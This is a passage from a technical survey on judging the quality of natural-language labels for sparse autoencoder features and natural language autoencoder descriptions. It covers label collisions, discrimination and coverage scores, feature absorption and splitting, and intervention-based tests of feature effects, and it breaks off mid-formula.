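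McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more but did not measure this. Identical wording could become more or less common, since explainers often write labels longer than the three words typical here. McCann's explanation, that there are far fewer short phrases than features, is also doubtful, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives a billion three-word sequences. The annotators sometimes knew more than their labels convey. They added notes to 70 features, and the notes on "plural nouns" features mention "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". Some of the collisions would disappear if the labels included such details.

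### Why detection scores miss collisions

McCann proves that if two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, they must get the same detection score. This follows because the score depends only on the label and on which passages activate the feature. McCann acknowledges that the premise is very strong. When it holds, failing to separate the two features is also hardly a flaw in the label, because no true description of when they activate could separate them on those passages.

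It is more worrying when two features have the same label but activate on different inputs. Suppose one feature activates on half of all mathematical terms and another on the other half, and both are labeled "mathematical terms". For each feature, the label has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. In general, one label can't exactly match the inputs that activate each of two such features. A test that measured precision well would therefore reveal the problem without looking at any other feature. Most detection tests don't measure it well, because they use randomly chosen passages, few of which contain mathematical terms.

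So distinguishability is not fully independent of agreement. Testing it mainly helps find errors that a practical test of agreement is likely to miss.

### Testing a label against its rivals

McCann's discrimination score tests whether a label fits its own feature better than it fits similar ones. It has five steps:

1. Run the model over a reference corpus and record which texts activate each feature.
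2. For feature $f$, choose the $k$ other features whose active texts overlap most with its own.
3. For each rival $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give a language model the label of $f$ and ask how probable it is that the feature is active on each text. Call the answer $J(t)$.
5. Count how often $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average over the rivals:

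$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+) > J(t^-)\,\big] .$$

A score of 1 means the label always identifies the right text, and guessing would give 0.5. The overlap in step 2 is the Jaccard index, which designers of fuzzy systems use to check that sets such as LOW and MEDIUM are distinct. They take a high index as a sign that the sets need to change, while here it is used to select the features whose labels most need testing.

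In an invented example, a feature activates only on plural nouns in algebra and is compared with eight rival features. Five respond to plural nouns in other settings and three to algebraic symbols. The label "plural nouns" separates the feature from the three symbol features, but a judge using it can only guess between the feature and each of the other five, so the label scores $(3 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.5)/8 = 0.69$. "Plural nouns in algebra" could score 1. The formula has a small flaw because it counts only strict wins. If the judge gave both texts in a pair the same probability whenever the label fitted both, the first label would score 0.38, so ties should count as half.

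McCann suggests eight rivals and four pairs for each, or 32 pairs per feature. With so few pairs, chance can move a score by about 0.17 either way, so a small difference between two labels' scores means little.

A bigger problem is that the score is undefined when one feature's active texts all lie inside another's. If $f$ activates on words beginning with "st" and $g$ on all words beginning with "s", no text activates $f$ without $g$, so step 3 has no texts to draw. Step 2 may also leave $g$ out because the two features can have a low Jaccard index. If $f$ is active on 100 of the 1,000 texts that activate $g$, the index is only 0.1, the same as for the narrow fuzzy set inside MEDIUM. Yet the broader label could easily end up on the narrower feature, and catching that error requires hard negatives such as "sun", which activates $g$ but not $f$.

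The score also tests only which of two texts fits the label better. "Movement" is far too broad a label for the feature for going back, but it could still separate that feature from rivals that respond to armies or calendars. A label can therefore have a good discrimination score but poor agreement.

A low score, however, may result from the features rather than the labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide one concept with no meaningful boundary between them. For example, two features might each respond to an arbitrary half of mathematical terms. Each feature looks fine in isolation, so the paper's system has a person compare the activating texts of similar features before anyone judges the labels. If the person can't find a difference, rewording the labels won't help, and an accurate label would have to mention that another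 feature covers the rest of the concept.

### Layers and the 101-fold penalty

McCann also offers a cheaper correction, which is to divide the detection score by the size of the collision cluster:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(f) = \frac{S_{\text{det}}(f)}{|C(f)|} .$$

It needs no further judging, but a "plural nouns" label with a detection score of 0.95 drops to 0.009. Whether that drop is reasonable depends partly on where the other 100 features are.

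| Label | Features | Places in the models |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

Of the 106 labels that cover more than one feature, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann treats these as clear collisions because features in different layers are different parts of the model. They are, but their labels need not differ. Each layer revises a token's vector and passes it on, so a model that represents plurality in one layer may well do so in the next. If a feature in each layer activates on plural nouns, "plural nouns" is the right label for both, and readers can distinguish them by layer number. McCann accepts that some collisions may be benign in this way and leaves separating them from harmful ones to later work.

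It seems best to require different labels only for features that compete within the same dictionary, and to list the matching features in other layers next to the label. An auditor needs that list because, as McCann points out, a claim such as "the model uses a plural-noun feature" means that it uses one of 101 such features, and switching off one may leave the others working.

Some of the collisions violate even this more lenient rule. The 101 features average more than five per place, and all ten features labelled "she" are in the same place.

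Even within a single dictionary, dividing a label's score by its cluster size is too crude. A perfect label that two features share gets 0.5, the same as a unique label that does no better than guessing on a balanced test. The penalty also depends on how many features someone has labelled so far, and a labeller can avoid it completely by adding a meaningless word. Reporting the cluster size separately, or its logarithm in bits, would give readers the same information without lowering an accurate label's score.

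### Do similar labels mean similar behaviour?

Bodenhofer and Bauer required the relations between words to hold between the corresponding fuzzy sets. Order and inclusion do not carry over to learned features. Similarity is more promising, since a reader will expect features labeled "French wine" and "Italian wine" to behave more alike than features labeled "French wine" and "semicolons".

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, measure something close to this. They turn each label into a vector with an embedding model, a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and list the features whose labels are nearest. They also list the features that are most often active in the same stretches of text. To build the second list, they divide 50,000 documents into chunks of 256 tokens and count, for each pair of features, the chunks in which both are active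 ($m_{11}$), only one is ($m_{10}$ or $m_{01}$), or neither is ($m_{00}$). The strength of association is the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}} .$$

If two features are each active in 100 of 10,000 chunks and share 50 of them, $\phi$ is 0.49. It would be 1 if they shared all 100, and about 0 if they shared only as many as chance predicts. The final score compares the two lists using a measure from search-engine research that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. A score near 1 means that the features with the most similar labels are also most often active together.

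Mercorio and colleagues tested the score against human judgement. Four experts rated 100 labels, 20 from each of five layers, for SAEs of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked at each feature's top activations and rated, from 1 to 4, how true the label was and how fully it covered the examples. The table gives the correlation between the average rating and each automatic score. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

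| Score | Gemma, Pearson | Gemma, Spearman | Llama, Pearson | Llama, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, six embedding set-ups | 0.53–0.66 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.53–0.60 |

SFAL mostly does better than fuzzing on Gemma and slightly worse on Llama. The SFAL experiments took two hours on one GPU, while the fuzzing scores for Gemma alone cost about $100 in fees.

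The comparison favours SFAL, though, because Mercorio and colleagues chose labels that covered the full range of SFAL scores but not the full range of fuzzing scores. A score usually correlates better with other measures when its values are widely spread. The experts also agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, where 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only top activations, so their ratings can't show whether a label would separate its feature from similar ones.

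Features that are active together often have unrelated meanings. Mercorio and colleagues give the example of a verb and its direct object, so accurate labels for "drink" and "coffee" could lower each other's scores. Conversely, features for Spanish and Portuguese text have similar labels but will rarely be active in the same 256 tokens. A correct label can also score badly just because its neighbours' labels are wrong.

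SFAL can even give collisions a high score. If several features in one dictionary all have the label "plural nouns" and are often active together, they score well because both their labels and their behaviour are close. Bodenhofer and Bauer's definition of order had the same weakness, because it allowed ties. SFAL is a reasonable way to find labels that are out of place among their neighbours, but a separate test is needed to check that neighbours with different behaviour have different labels.

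### Descriptions that identify without explaining

A description may separate its object from everything else and still be false. The clearest evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's whole activation vector for one token instead of a single feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

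The system consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives a vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2} ,$$

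where $\bar h$ is the average vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always answering with the average gives 0. Both models start by learning from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be attending to in a passage. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

To get a good reconstruction score, a description must contain enough information to distinguish its vector from others, which is roughly the distinguishability criterion for labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures only this. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The word list identifies the vector, and the reconstructor may not need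 the interpretation that characterises it. If someone replaced the interpretation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim was true.

Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbaliser consistently swaps the meanings of words, writing "recipe" for "king" and "king" for "recipe", and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong every time. The logical test for fuzzy rule bases fails to detect a swap of LOW and HIGH for the same reason.

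*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compared two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on ordinary summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They reached almost the same score, 0.70 and 0.68, although a language model rated only 7.6% of the first one's claims about the text as true, and 0.7% of the second one's. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. A small identifying detail may therefore account for most of the score.

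In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by changing each to a false alternative. The reconstruction detectably depended on about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested in a released autoencoder's descriptions. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected its score, but masking the content words ruined it, so the general topic seems to matter much more than the details.

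Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations per model, the test used one true account and several fluent false versions with one or two details changed. Scores run from 0% for guessing, estimated with shuffled evidence, to 100% for a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, automatic judges scored 58% to 74% when they only had to find the conversation that an account described. When a language model had to pick the true account from the false versions, it scored 12% using the description and at least 92% using the conversation itself. For Gemma-3-12B, it scored about 25% using the description. The descriptions were good enough to find the right conversation but left out or misstated most of the details that distinguished the true account from the false ones.

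### What the makers' work supports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof that a description is correct, because nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related to the vector in meaning. They advise looking for themes, trusting a claim more when it recurs over several tokens, and checking important conclusions by other methods. With their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 24% of claims about details.

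They also found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is evidence that the words matter, although the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the right topic. The test covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

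Editing the descriptions can address Denamganaï's worry about swapped meanings in a way that no reconstruction score could. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's own vector. Opus then gave odd numbers more often. This result would be very surprising if the autoencoder used "penalty" to mean something unrelated, so it answers the worry, at least for these words.

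The edit doesn't fully answer Šekrst and Geld. It shows that the description picked out a state that affects the choice of number, but that state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The verbaliser's choice among these is still untested. They propose putting the identifying and characterising parts of a description in separate fields, and marking the characterising part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. Feature labels could use the same layout. "Active on plural nouns in algebra" would go in the identifying field, where tests of agreement and discrimination can support it, and "makes the model choose a plural verb" would go in the characterising field.

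## Coverage: what do the labels leave undescribed?

The labels in a dictionary could all be accurate and still describe only a small part of what the model is doing. Coverage is the criterion for judging the whole set. In a fuzzy partition of temperature, it requires every temperature to have a word that fits well enough. For learned features, the nearest equivalent is how much of the model's activity on a given input passes through features whose labels fit that input.

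### Measuring coverage

The answer depends on how much weight each feature gets. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare whole dictionaries by weighting each feature by its average squared activation, which they call its energy. The same idea works for a single input. Let $z_i(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on input $x$, and let $L_i(x)$ be the degree to which its label fits $x$, or zero if it has no label. Let $e(x)$ be the part of the model's vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the dictionary's directions have length 1, a reasonable definition is

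$$\text{coverage}(x) = \frac{\sum_i L_i(x)\, z_i(x)^2}{\sum_i z_i(x)^2 + \|e(x)\|^2} .$$

This formula is part of the proposal, not of Suvorikova and colleagues' work. Suppose three features are active, with activations of 6, 3 and 2, and the missing part has length 4. If the feature with activation 3 has no label and the other two labels fit, coverage is $(36+4)/(36+9+4+16) = 0.62$. This is approximate because squared activations add up exactly only when the active directions are at right angles.

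The formula also misses the gap left when a label fits the input but mentions only part of what its feature contributes to the vector. SAE training encourages this kind of gap.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain how it happens. Let $s$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $t$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model represents "short" as $s+t$. One would expect the SAE to learn a feature for each direction and activate both on "short". But training penalises the total activation, and the SAE can lower it by moving a share $\delta$ of $s$ into the "short" feature. On "short", the S feature then has activation $1-\delta$ and the "short" feature has activation 1, and their sum is

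$$(1-\delta)\,s + (t + \delta s) = s + t .$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total activation falls from 2 to $2-\delta$. It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the S feature is completely inactive on "short" but still active on other S words. (This calculation lets the second direction grow longer than 1. If its length stays at 1, the "short" feature has activation 1.41 at full absorption, which is still less than 2.)

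Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small SAEs on artificial concepts. Absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. When the first concept occurred with the second 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the broader feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. An input that fits the label well can therefore activate the feature unusually weakly, which also violates graded fit.

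"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's vectors directly, to recognise each letter. For each letter, they took the feature that best matched the probe from SAEs in Google's public Gemma Scope collection. None of the SAEs did as well as the probe at recognising first letters.

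In one SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looks like a detector for initial S and has an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model and a probe for the first letter both get that word right. Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction is about a fifth as close to the probe's direction as 6510's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Setting 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from 1085's direction before zeroing it. So the feature labelled "short" was supplying the information about the first letter.

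Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their absorption rate is the share of words, among those the probe gets right, for which the letter's own features are all inactive and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, dominates the model's answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several features at once.

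### Why the gap doesn't show in the label

An explainer that receives only activating passages will see "sister", "seven" and "stone" highlighted and write "words beginning with S". Nothing in those passages could tell it that "short" is an exception. In the terms used for agreement, the label is too broad. (Chanin and colleagues describe the fault as low recall, because they treat the feature as a detector of the letter.)

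A scorer is unlikely to find the exception either, especially if it judges whole passages. If one token in 15 begins with S, about 88% of 32-token passages containing "short" also contain another S word. The feature will usually be active somewhere in such a passage, so the label's prediction counts as correct. The error shows up only if someone tests S words one at a time. That is easy for spelling because the words can be fully listed, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a text can be deceptive. Chanin and colleagues single out deception and bias as cases where such exceptions would matter most.

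The coverage formula doesn't help here. On "short", the active feature has a label that fits, so the formula counts its whole contribution as described, although half of that contribution's energy in the toy example represents the first letter. A reader who wants to know where the model represents first letters will search for that phrase, find feature 6510 and miss feature 1085, even though anyone who reads "short" can see that it starts with S.

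### Splitting

Absorption is a harmful variant of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Another Gemma Scope SAE, for example, has one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Zhang and colleagues define a split as narrower features whose sets barely overlap and together make up the broad feature's set. Both labels can then be accurate, and no L word is left out. In absorption, the feature that seems to represent the broad concept misses part of it.

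Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault. Chanin and colleagues say it need not be a problem, since the pieces are easy to identify and the finer distinction may be useful. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, object that it hides the broad concept the model uses and takes up features with variations of known concepts. For labelling, the most important question is whether words can express the boundary between the pieces. "Lowercase" and "uppercase" do this well, but no labels could do it for the incoherent splits that Kim and colleagues describe, because those splits have no boundary.

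### Training against absorption and splitting

Jin and colleagues attribute both effects to ordinary sparsity penalties being computed separately for each token. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. Each feature is paired with the other feature whose direction is most similar. For each of the two, the method takes the square root of the summed squared activations over the batch. It then adds the two roots and multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of the directions, so the penalty hardly affects unrelated features.

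A batch with five S words, one of them "short", shows why this helps. Without absorption, the S feature has activation 1 on all five words and the "short" feature has activation 1 on one. With full absorption, the S feature is active on only the other four, and the "short" feature has activation 1.41.

| Penalty | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | $5 + 1 = 6$ | $4 + 1.41 = 5.41$ |
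| Sum of roots over the batch | $\sqrt5 + 1 = 3.24$ | $\sqrt4 + \sqrt2 = 3.41$ |

Unlike the usual penalty, which favours absorption, the new one discourages it. Minimizing the sum of roots alone would leave some absorption, because the sum is lowest when about a third of the S direction has moved. Multiplying by similarity discourages the rest, because that factor reaches zero only when the directions are at right angles. Jin and colleagues therefore describe their theoretical guarantee as conditional, and the condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

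They trained five SAEs with each method on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features. The baseline was Batch TopK, a standard design. OrtSAE penalises similar directions, and Matryoshka SAEs require smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own. The reconstruction score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's output replaces the original vector, with 1 being a perfect score.

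| Method | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Reconstruction score | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 | 0.931 |

C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption still but slightly worse reconstruction, so the choice between them depends on how much that difference in reconstruction matters. The evidence on splitting is weak because the 95% confidence intervals for Batch TopK and C²R overlap, and on Qwen3-8B all four methods had exactly the same number of features per letter.

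The last column is the most useful for judging labels. Absorption varied fivefold between methods, but the label score, which tests one label at a time on unseen passages, barely changed. A high average label score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has no gaps from absorption.

### What no label reaches

Labels can't describe activity that the SAE leaves out of its reconstruction. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained, and this can look far better than it should. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. But a few extremely large values, which the model uses to manage attention, put about 99.9% of that variance along a single direction. Outside it, the SAEs missed 33% of the variance. If the dominant direction accounts for a share $w$ and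 the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{share missed elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{share missed overall}}{1-w} .$$

Across the models Delisle and Tan measured, the SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. These were fairly small SAEs trained on five million tokens from Wikipedia, so larger public ones may do better. The effect of excluding the dominant direction also depends on the SAE. Excluding it roughly doubled the missed share in Gemma Scope 2, but changed it by only 2% to 5% in several other public collections, partly because of how their makers had rescaled the data. The dominant direction can also distort a measure of how much the labels cover, since one good label for it could raise coverage to nearly 100%. It is safer to remove that direction before measuring coverage.

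The missing share also varies by layer and by text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22 on its test prompts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on text from one domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. So SAEs trained on a single domain can learn some of what a general-purpose dictionary misses. An auditor working on medical records, for instance, shouldn't rely on a coverage figure from web text.

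Other activity passes through features that have no label. The pipeline in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) lets the explainer answer "Uninterpretable" instead of guessing. This lowers coverage, but a guess would have hidden the gap. Such features may be common. They made up most of the sample that Meng and colleagues inspected. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of biological molecules, only 61 of 141 features had a pattern that a judge could recognise more often than chance. These are counts of features, so the share of activity that passes through unlabelled features could be higher or lower.

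Moderate losses at each stage compound. If an SAE reconstructs 80% of the activity, 70% of that passes through labelled features, and the labels fit 90% of the time, the labels cover only about 50% of the activity.

Natural language autoencoders rebuild the model's vector from words alone, which seems to be a more direct test of coverage. In such systems trained on three open models, however, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A measure of coverage therefore has to count only what true descriptions account for.

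### A different dictionary from each training run

Coverage can't simply be measured against a complete list of the model's features, because SAEs don't provide one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

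Some of the unshared features had good labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label had a detection score of 0.87, but the feature paired with it in the other run was almost unrelated. Someone with only the SAE from that other run would have had no label for the pattern and no sign that one was missing.

The lost activity may be small. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Removing features that recurred in nearly every run damaged reconstruction much more than removing four times as many features that almost never recurred. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the vector space in every run, so different runs were probably dividing up the same activity in different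 ways.

Delisle and Tan's results are compatible with this finding, even though 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt GPT-2 most had no match in another run. They trace the instability to the roughly 1% of features that jointly build the dominant direction, which an SAE can do in many equally good ways. When they left those features out of the ranking, at least 77.5% of the top 50 recurred across runs for every model that had shown the problem.

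The number of features that count as shared also depends on how they are compared. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, or have unrelated directions but always be active together. Most labels describe when a feature is active, so comparing activations would be more relevant to them than comparing directions.

Dictionary size raises the same doubt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what was already there, but others improved it. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure". An SAE with 768 features had none, and its error was noticeably higher where the phrase occurred. So at least part of the reconstruction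 error can be described in ordinary language.

However, larger dictionaries aren't simply more complete versions of smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, and this second SAE split many of those features into parts. It split the Albert Einstein feature into features for science, famous people, German, words beginning with a capital E and a few others. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features.

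Coverage should be measured as a share of the activity in the model's own vector, which, unlike the dictionary, doesn't depend on which SAE someone trains. This is why the formula above includes the reconstruction error. Even if every feature in the dictionary has an accurate label, the labels don't describe the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Coverage against distinguishability

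Adding features improves coverage. In Leask and colleagues' series of dictionaries for GPT-2, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304. But many of the extra features are close variants of existing ones, and their labels become harder to tell apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe them with six features, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one may learn nine combinations, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each coloured shape with one active feature instead of two. Each of the nine labels shares a word with four others, and no feature is simply "blue".

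In a fuzzy partition, the conflict comes from overlap between sets, and the designer settles it by choosing where neighbouring sets cross. Features in a dictionary may hardly overlap in the tokens they are active on, even when the meanings of their labels do overlap. For example, after absorption, the features labelled "starts with S" and "short" are never active on the same token. Their Jaccard index is 0, so a fuzzy designer would consider them perfectly distinct, even though every instance of "short" starts with S.

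Nobody chooses where that boundary falls. The closest thing to a control is a training setting such as the strength of C²R's penalty. Doubling the penalty from Jin and colleagues' preferred value reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but lowered the reconstruction score from 0.963 to 0.952. The penalty applies to the whole dictionary, so it can't set the boundary between two particular words.

Someone labelling a finished dictionary can still label a group of features. "Starts with L" accurately describes the lowercase and uppercase features together, and each can keep its narrower label. Grouping works less well for absorption. The group for "starts with S" would have to include the "short" feature and every other feature that has absorbed part of the S direction. Finding these features requires a separate probe for the letter, because their labels don't show that they encode it.

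## Effects: does the label say what the feature does to the model's output?

Most feature labels describe which inputs activate a feature, but not how the feature affects the model's output. A label such as "years" can be accurate about the inputs even if the rest of the model ignores the feature. Researchers say a concept is encoded in a feature if the feature's activation carries information about it, and used if the model's output depends on that information. Testing whether a label agrees with the activations can show only that the concept is encoded, so finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

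### Swapping one activation for another

Huang and colleagues, who had found an average F1 of 0.56 for GPT-2 XL's best labels, also tested whether such labels predict effects. They used interchange interventions, which they illustrate with the prompt "The year after Y is". For a neuron labelled "years", the test has four steps:

1. Give the model a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
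2. Give it a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", which it normally completes with 2024.
3. While the model processes the base prompt, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
4. Read the answer. If it is 2001, the neuron carried the year that the model used. If it is still 2024, the neuron didn't, at least in this task.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the source prompt's answer.

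Huang and colleagues ran tasks covering six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, times and plurals. The model had to convert miles to kilometres, for example, or name a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to that concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on together.

Neurons chosen by label did about as well as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept's tokens did far better. In the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

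This 2023 result is weaker evidence of a gap between encoding and use than it looks. Many of the labels were wrong about inputs, so choosing neurons by label often meant choosing the wrong ones. Both prompts in a pair also contained an instance of the concept, so the test measured whether a neuron distinguishes one instance from another, which its label doesn't imply. For example, a neuron with the same activation on every year fits the label "years" exactly, but replacing its activation on 2023 with its activation on 2000 changes nothing. A fairer test would take the replacement activation from a prompt without a year and check whether the model stops treating 2023 as a year.

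### Labels written from the output side

An explainer given only the text that activates a feature has no direct evidence of how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide such evidence by giving the explainer a list of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They obtain this list in two ways.

Vocabulary projection doesn't run the model on any text. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for each token, a score that it then converts into a probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same step to the feature's direction $d$:

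$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d) ,$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This treats the feature as if it acted directly on the output and skips all the layers in between, which may be why the labels were less accurate for early layers.

The other method, token change, measures the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages while holding the feature's activation at a high value, then average the change in each token's logit. The explainer then labels the feature from the tokens whose logits changed most.

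One of their examples shows why both a feature's inputs and its effects on the output matter. The feature is active on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would suggest alone.

The researchers scored the labels with two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In the output test, the model being studied continues open-ended prompts while the researchers hold the feature at several strengths. They do the same with two random features, and a judge picks the set of texts that best matches the label. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The table gives pass rates for one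 group of SAEs from each of two models, with margins of error of two to three percentage points.

| Evidence behind the label | Llama-3.1 8B, input | Llama-3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| Token change | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three, written up as one label | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |
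| All three labels joined end to end | 39.1% | 55.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based labels describe effects better and that combined labels do best on both tests. For Gemma-2, combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on each test. But in the table, token change beats activating text on the output test by only 3.5 points for Llama and not at all for GPT-2. The clearer finding is that labels based on output evidence alone describe inputs poorly, but adding output evidence to activating text improves the description of inputs.

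A feature's input-based and output-based labels can also both pass their tests and still be unrelated. Among 100 features whose labels had both passed, the two labels were similar in 41% of cases and unrelated in 13%. In the rest, one label was broader than the other or each described a different part of the feature's role.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. Someone who steers the model by amplifying a feature labelled "war" might therefore make it write less about war. A label should say whether the feature promotes or suppresses the concept.

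### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues score output-based labels by how much easier they are to guess from the model's text after an intervention. They take passages that activate the feature, cut each off at the first activating token, and let the model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature raised. A scorer then reads each text and gives the probability that it contains an amplified amount of whatever the label names. If $\ell$ is the label, the score is

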